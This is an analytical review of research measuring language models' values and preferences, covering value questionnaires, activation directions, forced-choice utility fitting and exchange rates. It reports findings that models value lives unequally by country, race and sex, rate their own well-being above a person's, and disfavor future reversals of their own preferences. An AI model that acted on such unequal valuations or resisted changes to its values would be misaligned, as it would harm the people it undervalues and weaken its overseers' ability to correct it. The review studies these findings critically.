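This pattern is enough to produce the human map. Suppose each value's score is the cosine of its angle from the anchored value, so that the anchored value scores 1 and a value directly opposite scores −1. If the anchors are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between any two values is exactly the cosine of the angle between them. With 19 values, neighbors would correlate at 0.95 and values on opposite sides at about −0.99. MDS would turn these correlations into a perfect circle.

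The result still shows that models can play characters with coherent values, because the prompt mentions only one value and the model has to work out how such a person would answer questions about the other 18. But the map describes the whole range of characters, not the Assistant that people normally talk to. The basic prompt comes closer to measuring the Assistant, and its poor fit doesn't show that the Assistant's values are incoherent. A person with very settled values would also give nearly the same answers 300 times, and those answers wouldn't form a circle either.

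The average scores give some evidence about the models' stated priorities. For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of values correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking. Most models put caring for close others near the top and power over others near the bottom, as people do. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, whose ranking had little in common with the human one.

A model can rank values in a similar order to people but differ in how strongly it favors or rejects them. When GPT-4 answered under various names at a temperature of 0, it put power over others 2.82 points below its average answer, compared with 1.40 points for people. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found models outside the human range even though other studies find a familiar order of values.

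### Sorting 140 statements

On a questionnaire, a respondent can call every value important. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a task that prevents this, much as forced choices between outcomes do. People and models sorted the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight in each of the two outer columns and 28 in the middle one.

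Q methodology groups people who sort the statements in similar ways. The 35 participants, living in 22 countries, fell into three groups, whose viewpoints the researchers named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The researchers worked out a typical sort for each viewpoint and used each statement's positions in the three sorts as its coordinates on a human map. Leaving out any one person barely changed the viewpoints, but a different group of 35 people might have produced different ones.

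Twelve models ranked all the statements, and software assigned the ranks to columns. Each model did the ranking ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, for 240 sorts in total. For each model and temperature, the researchers ran principal component analysis on the ten sorts to find the directions in which the sorts vary most. They kept three directions as the map and compared it with the human map using Procrustes alignment and representational similarity analysis (RSA). On both measures, 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.

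| Model | Correlation between repeated sorts | Procrustes similarity to people | RSA correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.174 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 | −0.040 |
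| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.759 | 0.047 | −0.012 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |

Agreement with people was weak for every model, and newer models weren't consistently closer. Raising the temperature to 0.7 brought some models closer to people and moved others further away. GPT-3.5-Turbo's Procrustes similarity rose to 0.341, for example, while DeepSeek-V3's fell to 0.234.

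Three models have no score because they gave the same order every time. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average sort. If all ten sorts are identical, this leaves only zeros, so there are no directions of variation and no coordinates for the statements. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat these scores as undefined rather than very high or very low. The method can't map the priorities of a model that always ranks the statements the same way, even though such a model arguably has the clearest priorities of all.

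The other scores have a related problem, because they may reflect how much a model's answers vary as well as how it organizes values. The human map shows where each viewpoint puts the statements, while a model's map shows how its ten sorts differ from each other. For a consistent model, those differences may be mostly noise. Among the models with defined scores, the less consistent ones tended to match people better, and the correlation between consistency and Procrustes similarity was about −0.82 at both temperatures.

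A simpler comparison avoids this difficulty. The researchers correlated each model's average sort with each of the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. Across models, the median of these correlations was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332, so the models' priorities also seemed quite unlike people's.

The prompt's wording may explain much of this. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average orders under the two wordings had a correlation of only 0.099 at a temperature of 0, and 0.302 at 0.7. If two equally noisy measurements of the same thing have a correlation of 0.099, neither can be expected to have a correlation above √0.099, or 0.31, with anything else. GPT-5.1 may therefore have had little chance of matching people on this task. The check covered one model with three sorts per wording, so it doesn't show how unstable the other models were.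 Ranking 140 statements at once is also harder than rating them separately, which could help explain why Rozen and colleagues found much better agreement on the order of values.

### A circle from the questions alone

A model can produce the circle without answering the questionnaire. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used networks to turn each of the 57 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The best of their five networks produced 4,096 numbers per question, and the researchers treated each position in the list as if it were a respondent.

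In raw embeddings, opposite values don't have negative correlations, because all the questions share a style and much of their wording. Pellert and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average embedding of all 57 questions from each question's embedding. This is the same operation as centering each person's answers, with each position in the embedding taking the place of a person.

The 171 correlations between pairs of values then had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ones, explaining 55 percent of the variation. MDS produced a recognizable circle. After Procrustes alignment, the agreement with the human map was 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, which Pellert and colleagues call fair. Questions about the same value were also slightly more consistent with each other than they are in human answers. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, averaged 0.77 for the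 embeddings and 0.70 for people, and was about −0.05 for lists of random numbers.

The questionnaire and the theory behind it are public, so the networks may have seen both in training. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since nothing they gave the networks mentioned the aim of recovering the circle. Whether or not the networks memorized the material, an embedding of a question contains no answer to it. A network can therefore produce the circle from knowledge of what value words mean and how people write about them, without having any priorities of its own. A chatbot that produces the circle when it plays different characters may be using the same knowledge.

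Some of the human circle probably has the same origin, since anyone who understands the questions will tend to give similar answers to "form his views independently" and other descriptions of independence. But the embeddings left 45 percent of the variation unexplained, and part of that may reflect differences between what words mean and what people want. A partial correlation that controls for the embeddings, like the one that controls for word statistics in concept maps, could show whether a chatbot's answers also contain structure that the embeddings don't explain.

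Question wording can also affect a model's stated priorities. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that questionnaire items contain cues that let models recognize the trait being measured and give socially desirable answers. Models answered different items about the same trait consistently on the questionnaires, but this consistency disappeared when the researchers measured how likely the models were to generate different responses to realistic requests.

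### Value directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for the circle in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. This avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied Schwartz's ten original values, mainly in three small models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1. The models first answered 26,334 real user requests, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritize a particular value.

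Another model judged whether each answer expressed the value. The researchers averaged the activations for the answers that did and subtracted the average for those that did not, which gave a direction in the space of activations. They did this separately for the ordinary answers and the instructed ones, then calculated the axis that each value's two directions had most in common.

For Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components captured 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten shared axes. Ten points can vary in at most nine directions, so two components would have captured only 22 percent if the variation had been spread evenly. The values also formed groups that resembled the four regions of the circle. The researchers took the axes from ordinary conversations, so this is better evidence that the model organizes values this way than a questionnaire would provide.

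The match with Schwartz's theoretical circle itself was modest, though. The researchers aligned the axes with the circle and calculated the proportion of variation it explained. They did the same with random directions for comparison.

| Model | Four regions | Random directions | Ten values | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
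| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

The scores for the four regions are high, but random directions score almost as well because four points can easily be rotated and rescaled to roughly fit four others. With all ten values, two of the three models were barely better than random directions. All three beat the score of about 0.17 that the researchers got by shuffling the names of the values. There is therefore reasonable evidence for a broad grouping of values in Qwen2.5-7B, but only weak evidence for a full circle in the activations.

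The directions do affect what the models write. When Han and colleagues added a value's direction to Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the model's score for that value on the English questionnaire rose by an average of 1.86 points out of 6 if the direction came from ordinary answers and 2.44 if it came from instructed answers. The effect also appeared in other languages and in free-form answers. In text-based games, adding the power direction increased power-seeking, and adding the benevolence direction reduced it.

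These experiments show that the directions don't come only from the questionnaire's wording, but they don't show what the model prioritizes when nobody intervenes. A model could have a clear internal direction for power, next to the one for achievement, and rarely act on it. The directions from ordinary answers may also partly represent topics, since requests about locks and insurance will produce more answers that express security.

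### Factors from models' own answers

Schwartz's values may be the wrong set for language models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to find a better set by extracting values from text that models had written and then measuring them in new answers. They identified five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. These factors formed their own circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following.

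Ye and colleagues also lacked a population to sample. Their 693 "subjects" were 33 models that each answered under 21 prompts based on Rozen's value anchors, so much of the variation came from characters the models had been told to play. The five factors fitted the data better than Schwartz's values did, scoring 0.68 on a standard index compared with 0.56 for his four regions and 0.23 for his ten values, but a common minimum for an acceptable fit is 0.90. The comparison also favored the five factors because the researchers had derived them from half of the same data, whereas they assigned the measured values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

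Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models without assigning them characters. Contreras wrote 300 questions about tendencies that matter for chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models' answers revealed five factors, including deference, boldness and verbosity, which reappeared almost unchanged in a second set of runs. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the statements, with an average correlation of −0.07. The models' self-descriptions also had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behavior.

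A stable factor may also have little to do with values. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on values, personality, emotions and other subjects. A single component explained 47.1 percent of the variation between models' scores. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about inner experiences, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. When told to answer as a typical human, the models differed less on many of the questions that had separated them. Two models can therefore get different scores on a value questionnaire partly because one is more willing to describe itself as having experiences.

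## Utilities fitted to forced choices between outcomes

A model can choose between two outcomes without having to describe itself. Mazeika and colleagues used such choices to place outcomes ranging from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact on one scale. The choices follow a fairly consistent order, and the researchers concluded that language models have developed value systems of their own. Other explanations of that order are possible.

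### From 500 outcomes to 500 utilities

The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, some about the world, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and others about "you", such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They tested 23 models, 18 of them open-weight. Each prompt presented two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and asked the model to answer "A" or "B" to show which implied state of the world it would prefer. The researchers asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, at a temperature of 1, and treated the proportion of the 20 replies that favored an outcome as the probability of choosing it.

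Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and comparing them all would take about 2.5 million replies per model. The researchers used only 8,965 pairs, or 7 percent. They first had the model compare each outcome with two others and fitted rough utilities to its choices. They then added pairs in batches of 500, favoring pairs whose outcomes had close utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the utilities after each batch. Choosing pairs with close utilities saves effort because almost any chooser will take $500,000 over $10, while a choice between $500,000 and an apartment in New York is harder to predict.

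The final fit is a Thurstonian model in which every outcome has its own mean and variance, so 1,000 numbers summarize the 8,965 probabilities. To test it, the researchers drew other pairs at random and checked how often the outcome with the higher fitted utility was the one the language model chose more often.

### How well one scale fits

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on a program that answered "A" or "B" at random.

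| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of replies for the more popular outcome in a pair | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% |

The first figure for random answers is above 50 percent because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The paper puts the rate of cycles below 1 percent for the largest models, although its figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5 percent.

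The fit was better for models with greater general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects. Across models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with prediction accuracy and at −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate.

Revelle's example showed that a Thurstonian model can fit random rankings almost perfectly. Testing the fitted utilities on new pairs avoids this problem. The random program's utilities predicted its held-out choices no better than guessing, so GPT-4o's 92 percent accuracy reflects a real order in its choices.

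That order could still be coarse. For example, a chooser might sort the outcomes into six classes of equal size, from terrible to wonderful, always take the outcome from the better class, and choose arbitrarily within a class. Two random outcomes come from different classes five times in six. The fitted utilities would predict all of those choices and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 92 percent. Cycles could occur only when all three outcomes came from one class, which happens in one triple in 36, and a quarter of those triples would form a cycle, for an overall rate of 0.7 percent. High accuracy and rare cycles are therefore good evidence that a model separates broad classes of outcomes, but weak evidence about the distances between outcomes in the same class.

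The method gives similar results on a newer model. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) used nearly the same prompt and the same kind of fit on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The study asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. Only 0.22 percent of the sampled triples formed cycles, and the utilities matched 92.79 percent of the observed preferences.

The design of the scenarios explains part of this result. A panel of experts helped develop 48 educational principles, and each principle became three scenarios, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. A model that ranked these three groups in that order and chose arbitrarily between scenarios in the same group would already reach an accuracy of about 84 percent.

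### Gambles and means to an end

A utility scale is more informative if it also predicts choices under uncertainty. If a chooser maximizes expected utility, the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if $100 has a utility of 1.0 and $0 has a utility of −0.6, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.2. If the utility fitted to a model's choices between the gamble and other outcomes is 0.5, the error is 0.3.

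Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The trend was weaker (−0.68) when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the chances the model gives them.

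The Thurstonian fit doesn't guarantee this agreement, because it relies on inconsistent choices and not on attitudes to risk. The trend is therefore better evidence that the scale is meaningful than another good fit to ordinary choices would be. But it shows only that more capable models come closer to the formula, not that any follows it exactly.

A further experiment tested whether models value some things as means to others. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob can work hard for a promotion, with a 70 percent chance of getting it and a 30 percent chance of burnout, or not work for it, with a 20 percent chance of getting it. If the promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working for it 0.2. More capable models' utilities fitted this pattern better. When the probabilities were unrealistic, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the fit was much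 worse and didn't improve with capability. The utilities therefore seem to reflect what models know about causes and effects in the ordinary world.

### Activations and free choices

The researchers next looked for the utilities inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time, recorded its activations, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance. The probe's predictions of choices were hardly better than guessing for the smallest models, but for larger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, they were almost as accurate as predictions from the fitted utilities.

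Each probe was given activations for only one outcome at a time, so large models must represent something close to utility even when they aren't comparing outcomes. The result doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose. If pleasant outcomes tend to have high utilities, a probe could succeed by detecting how pleasant a description sounds. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher would have to change the activations and see whether the choices changed too, as Han and colleagues did with value directions.

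The team also asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the outcome with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6 percent of the time. With ten possible paintings, a random guess would match the highest-utility painting 10 percent of the time.

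This result suggests that the utilities depend on more than the "A" or "B" format. However, a famous painting could be chosen in both tests because people write about it most, and the free answers are still statements about an imaginary fire. Experiments that give a model something to gain or lose are a stronger test.

### Convergence between models

Models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues grouped each model with the four closest to it in score and measured how much their utilities varied. This variation correlated at −0.98 with MMLU scores. They suggest that overlapping training data leads models toward the same values.

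Less noise in larger models' measured utilities could produce the same trend. Suppose the true utilities of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. If half the variation in two small models' measured utilities is noise, their measured correlation will be 0.45. If noise accounts for 5 percent of the variation in two large models, their measured correlation will be 0.86. The models would seem to converge with size even though their true utilities were equally similar at both sizes. Small models did answer less consistently, so noise probably explains some of the convergence.

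### Political preferences and simulated people

To map political preferences, the researchers measured utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. To place politicians on the map, they told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as more than 30 different figures, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and the average member of a party. In a principal component analysis of all the utilities, the first direction ran from the political left to the right and captured 74.0 percent of the variation, while the second captured 8.8 percent. Most of the language models formed a tight cluster on the left.

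The map compares models with Llama's simulations of politicians, not with politicians' own answers. Some of the simulated results are plausible, such as the correlations of 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 between Sanders and Trump. But if Llama exaggerated Republican positions, for example, the models would look further from Republicans than they are. The close grouping of the models is more reliable than their distance from any politician, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the simulations are.

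The researchers also used simulated people to test whether training could change a model's utilities. Llama 3.3 70B played a citizens' assembly, with six characters from US census data voting on each question. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the proportions of votes. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, and its position on the political map moved away from the cluster. Training can therefore change stated preferences, and the change carries over to new comparisons.

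The result doesn't show that the new preferences match those of the US public. The instructions told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views, but told simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. That difference could have moved the assembly's votes to the right. Mazeika and colleagues describe both experiments as proofs of concept because language models stood in for people.

Autenrieth compared GPT-5.1 with 23 human experts, who rated the importance of the educational principles. The model largely shared the experts' common views and differed mainly on questions that divided them. For example, it favored scenarios in which an AI responds to students' emotions, but only one of the 17 experts in the final round thought an AI should simply provide emotional support itself. Eight wanted it to notice stress and refer students to people, and eight thought the right approach depended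 on the situation. Because the experts gave ratings and the model made forced choices, the comparison covers only broad priorities, not the sizes of utilities.

### Power and changes of values

Some of the measured preferences are directly relevant to safety. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and correlated these scores with the models' utilities. More capable models increasingly disfavored outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with capability.

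The researchers also described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed. If outcome A has a utility of 2 and outcome B a utility of −1, a future in which the model prefers B to A is a reversal of size 3. More capable models were more averse to large reversals than to small ones. The researchers add that this doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. Any consistent ranking might also produce this pattern, since a chooser that thinks curing a disease is much better than spreading it will probably dislike a future in which it thinks the opposite.

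### Exchange rates

The study's most striking numbers are exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. The researchers measured the utilities of different quantities of each good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the quantity. The slope a determines how much each doubling adds to the utility, and b is the utility of one unit. Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If goods X and Y have the same slope, then

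N_X / N_Y = exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)

At a slope of 1, a gap of 2.3 between the values of b means ten units of X are worth one unit of Y. At a slope of 0.1, the same gap would mean ten billion units of X are worth one unit of Y.

A flat curve magnifies errors in the same way. If the measured gap is wrong by 0.2, the exchange rate is off by a factor of 1.2 at a slope of 1 and by a factor of 7.4 at a slope of 0.1. At the lower slope, a true rate of 2 to 1 could appear as 15 to 1, or as nearly 4 to 1 in the opposite direction.

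The researchers discarded a good if its curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, but this rule doesn't remove flat curves. With a slope of 0.1, utility rises by only 0.46 as the quantity grows from 0.1 to 10 units. The measured utilities could typically differ from the curve by 0.2, almost half of that rise, and the good would still be kept.

If two goods have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on the quantities, so any quoted rate needs to specify them. Suppose b is the same for both goods, but X has a slope of 0.5 and Y a slope of 1. One unit of Y is then worth one unit of X, but ten units of Y are worth 100 units of X.

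### Observed and extrapolated rates

Some exchange rates can be estimated directly from the choices, without fitting a curve. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, so it favored neither outcome. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and it chose the car over $1,000. It therefore treated the car as worth between $1,000 and $10,000.

The study similarly had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the amount at which the model switched to the later payment. GPT-4o's switching points closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which people's choices also tend to follow. If a model treats $2,000 in 20 months as equal to $1,000 now, a hyperbolic curve predicts that it will switch at $4,000 for a delay of 60 months, while an exponential curve predicts $8,000. The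 researchers could distinguish the two curves because they offered amounts above and below each prediction.

Many of the rates for people's well-being are extrapolated from the choices that models made. Those choices involved quantities from about 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), so no direct choice could show a rate above 100 to 1. The published chart of GPT-4o's rates, however, uses a scale from 1/100,000 to 1,000. Rates near the ends of that scale depend on the logarithmic curve holding for quantities that the models never compared.

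### Rates for GPT-4o and later models

According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as equal to about ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as equal to about ten Christians'. Nigeria ranked highest of the 11 countries and the United States lowest. GPT-4o also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked, so a developer who relied on direct questions could miss the pattern.

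A rate of 10 to 1 is small enough to check directly. A researcher could ask GPT-4o to choose between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, then vary the numbers. If the model still chose the one person, the result would no longer depend on the fitted curve.

These measurements describe a model that was current in early 2025. The forum post *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, by the blogger Arctotherium, applies a similar method to models from later that year. In questions about saving people from terminal illness, GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white people about one-twentieth as much as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people one-eighth as much as black people and one-eighteenth as much as South Asians. Every model favored women over men to some degree. xAI's Grok 4 Fast came closest to treating people equally by race and sex.

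Models from several companies show the same bias, so the GPT-4o result is unlikely to be an accident of one model. The sizes of the ratios are much less certain, since they have the same weaknesses as the original ones. One estimate from Claude Haiku 4.5's choices puts the value of unauthorized immigrants at 7,000 times that of US immigration officers. These results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would choose. Grok's results suggest that such biases are avoidable, and Arctotherium suspects that xAI removed them deliberately.

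### The case for emergent values

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* presents the study as a challenge to the view that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data. It argues that if models only repeated scattered opinions, their choices would be inconsistent. The researchers asked each question separately, so a model couldn't use its earlier answers to stay consistent. Yet one set of utilities predicted choices between outcomes as different as a coffee mug and a discovery in physics, and the same utilities helped predict choices about gambles and answers to open questions.

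Mazeika and colleagues use "value system" in the sense of decision theory. If, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and its preferences contain no cycles, a utility function can represent those preferences. They see utilities as a way to describe whatever an agent values, without implying that the agent is selfish or calculating. The claim that a model has a value system is testable, because a utility function would not fit inconsistent choices. They acknowledge that utilities don't give a complete account of values. An absolute rule against lying, for example, would need an infinite utility.

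By this definition, the largest models come close to having a value system. It is less clear that they have values in the ordinary sense of aims that would guide their actions.

### What a consistent order implies

A program with no values can pass the basic tests. For example, if it always picked the option with fewer letters and settled ties alphabetically, its choices would contain no cycles, and a utility function would represent all of them.

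A rule as simple as counting letters can't explain the researchers' other results. It wouldn't give gambles sensible utilities or make hard work valuable only when it leads to a promotion. The order of the outcomes also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions for GPT-4o into six other languages.

A more plausible alternative is that the model predicts which outcome a thoughtful person would call better. People mostly agree that a cure is better than a plague and $5,000 better than a mug. A model that had learned their judgments would rank outcomes consistently, handle gambles sensibly and have activations that reflect how good each outcome is. More capable models would do this better, and models trained on similar text would give similar answers. So all the main trends would appear even if the model had no aims of its own.

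The simulated politicians make this explanation more credible. Llama 3.3 70B produced very different utilities when simulating Sanders and Trump, so a model can give answers with a recognizable political order without holding the views behind them. The same may be true of its default answers, which could express the views of the Assistant, the character that Marks and colleagues say post-training selects.

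One could reply that the Assistant is the character people use. If it controls a company's computers and consistently favors some outcomes, the consequences may be the same whether the model "has" those values or plays a character that does. That is a good reason to measure them, but only if the character acts on the preferences it states. A good fit to its statements can't show that it does.

The trend toward more consistent choices in more capable models also has a simpler explanation. Small models often misread questions or favor one answer letter, which makes their choices inconsistent. More capable models make fewer of these errors, so their choices would be more consistent even if their values, or lack of them, were the same.

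### What "prefer" means in the prompt

Many of the outcomes make little literal sense for a language model, which can't paddle a kayak or live in an apartment. To answer, it has to imagine being a person or judge how valuable the thing generally is. Either way, its choice reveals little about what the model itself would want. Outcomes about policies or world events don't have this problem, so their utilities are easier to interpret.

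The prompt is also ambiguous because it presents outcomes as observations, which can carry other information. A report that someone saved ten people from a disease may suggest that the disease is common where they live. A prompt can reduce this ambiguity by stating that the people would otherwise die.

Mazeika and colleagues discuss a related limitation: the prompt doesn't specify the initial state of the world. A model that believes scientists have already cured cancer may give little utility to the statement that cancer has been cured. Two models could then get different utilities because their beliefs differ, though the researchers think this had little effect in practice.

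A model forced to choose might pick arbitrarily, as a person does when told to answer a question they find absurd. Arbitrary picks wouldn't form an order that predicts new choices, so they can't explain most of the data. But they could explain the close comparisons, where GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. The researchers interpret these answers as expressing indifference.

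They could also express an inability to compare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences are often incomplete because some values have no common measure. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what someone cares about. They wrote about people, before the study of utilities appeared, but the same could be true of models.

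Varying the $3,000 offered against the car could distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4o valued the car and $3,000 equally, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it couldn't compare them, it should have no preference across a range of amounts. The reported choices at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 fit both explanations. A Thurstonian model gives the car a single mean utility either way.

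## Experiments that change how the question is asked

When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It may have valued them equally, been unable to compare them, or leaned toward the letter A. Asking in only one way can't separate these explanations, so researchers have kept the outcomes the same and changed the question by adding a neutral answer, setting a different writing task, or putting extra options on the list.

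### Models that always answer "A"

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model is expressing indifference when it gives the same letter in both orders. A model that has no preference but must reply "A" or "B" can choose at random or use one letter as a placeholder. Combining the replies from both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which is the right result for two equally valued outcomes. To test this, the researchers fitted utilities with and without combining the orders. For a wide range of models, the utilities fitted with the orders combined predicted held-out choices markedly better.

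The better fit shows that combining the orders is good practice, but it doesn't show that choosing by letter expresses indifference. Suppose a model adds 5 nats to whichever option is labeled A. If it prefers a parrot to a hamster by 10 nats, it chooses the parrot at least 99 percent of the time under either letter. If it prefers the parrot by only 0.5 nats, it chooses the parrot with probability 0.996 as option A and 0.011 as option B, for an average of 0.503. In 20 replies, this looks like an even split, although the model prefers the parrot. Combining the orders would improve the fit here too, because it stops the letter from favoring either animal.

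The researchers also varied the form of the question for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated it, changed its capitalization and punctuation, added typing errors, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". They also asked the question after a long software task with code and a bug report. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, while randomly generated utilities did not.

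These checks are good evidence that the utilities don't depend on a particular phrase or label. They are weaker evidence about contexts that bear on the choice, since a bug report gives a model no reason to value a life differently. A stable ranking of outcomes also doesn't imply identical behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude behaves somewhat differently in different languages.

Rating scales seem more fragile than choices between two outcomes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's full text instead of its number, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys.

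### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would still value lives in different countries unequally when it had a neutral option. They used the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study, asked about every pair in both directions, and repeated each question three times. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison, so every country got the same score.

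Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o constructs its preferences in response to the format, and that these preferences are a product of the test rather than deeply ingrained biases. The neutral answers do show that the model doesn't express the ranking when it has a neutral option. But the four-point scale also produced unequal valuations without the fitted curves that Mazeika and colleagues used, so the inequality can't come only from those curves. Neutral answers also don't rule out bias, since a prejudiced person might tick "no preference" too. Developers may well have trained GPT-4o to answer that all lives are equal, which would make the neutral answer a poor test of how it chooses when it can't give one.

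A model that values all lives equally could still produce a steady ranking if it always broke ties in the same way, for example by favoring the poorer country. A tiebreaker should stop mattering once one side has more people. If GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as ten in the United States, it should choose one Japanese life over five American lives, whereas if it valued them equally and only broke ties in Japan's favor, it should choose the five.

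The more relevant format also depends on how people use the model. An assistant discussing ethics can decline to rank countries, but a system assigning the last hospital bed has to choose, so its forced choices would matter even if it had no preference before the question.

### Neutral answers and the gap between statements and choices

Allowing neutral answers also affects how well a model's general statements match its choices in particular cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. They measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values should generally take priority. They measured revealed preferences by having the models choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas and recording which values each chosen action served. Sometimes the models had to pick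 a side, and sometimes they could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended.

When allowed to answer neutrally, the models did so on 48 to 100 percent of the questions about stated preferences. In the dilemmas, neutral answer rates varied more by model family. Llama models still mostly picked a side, while versions of an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model almost never did.

The researchers discarded the neutral answers, ranked the values using the rest, and correlated each model's stated and revealed rankings. When the models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation varied widely between models. Allowing neutral answers only in the stated test raised the correlation, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in both tests lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

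The increase makes sense if models have firm priorities between some values and pick arbitrarily between others, because discarding the neutral answers leaves mainly the choices based on firm priorities. The decrease is harder to interpret. The stated test had 1,200 questions, so a model that was neutral 98 percent of the time would leave only 24 answers from which to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero could mean that too few choices remained, not that the model's choices contradicted its statements. Mahajan and colleagues also consider this correlation unreliable and recommend including neutral answers in the analysis.

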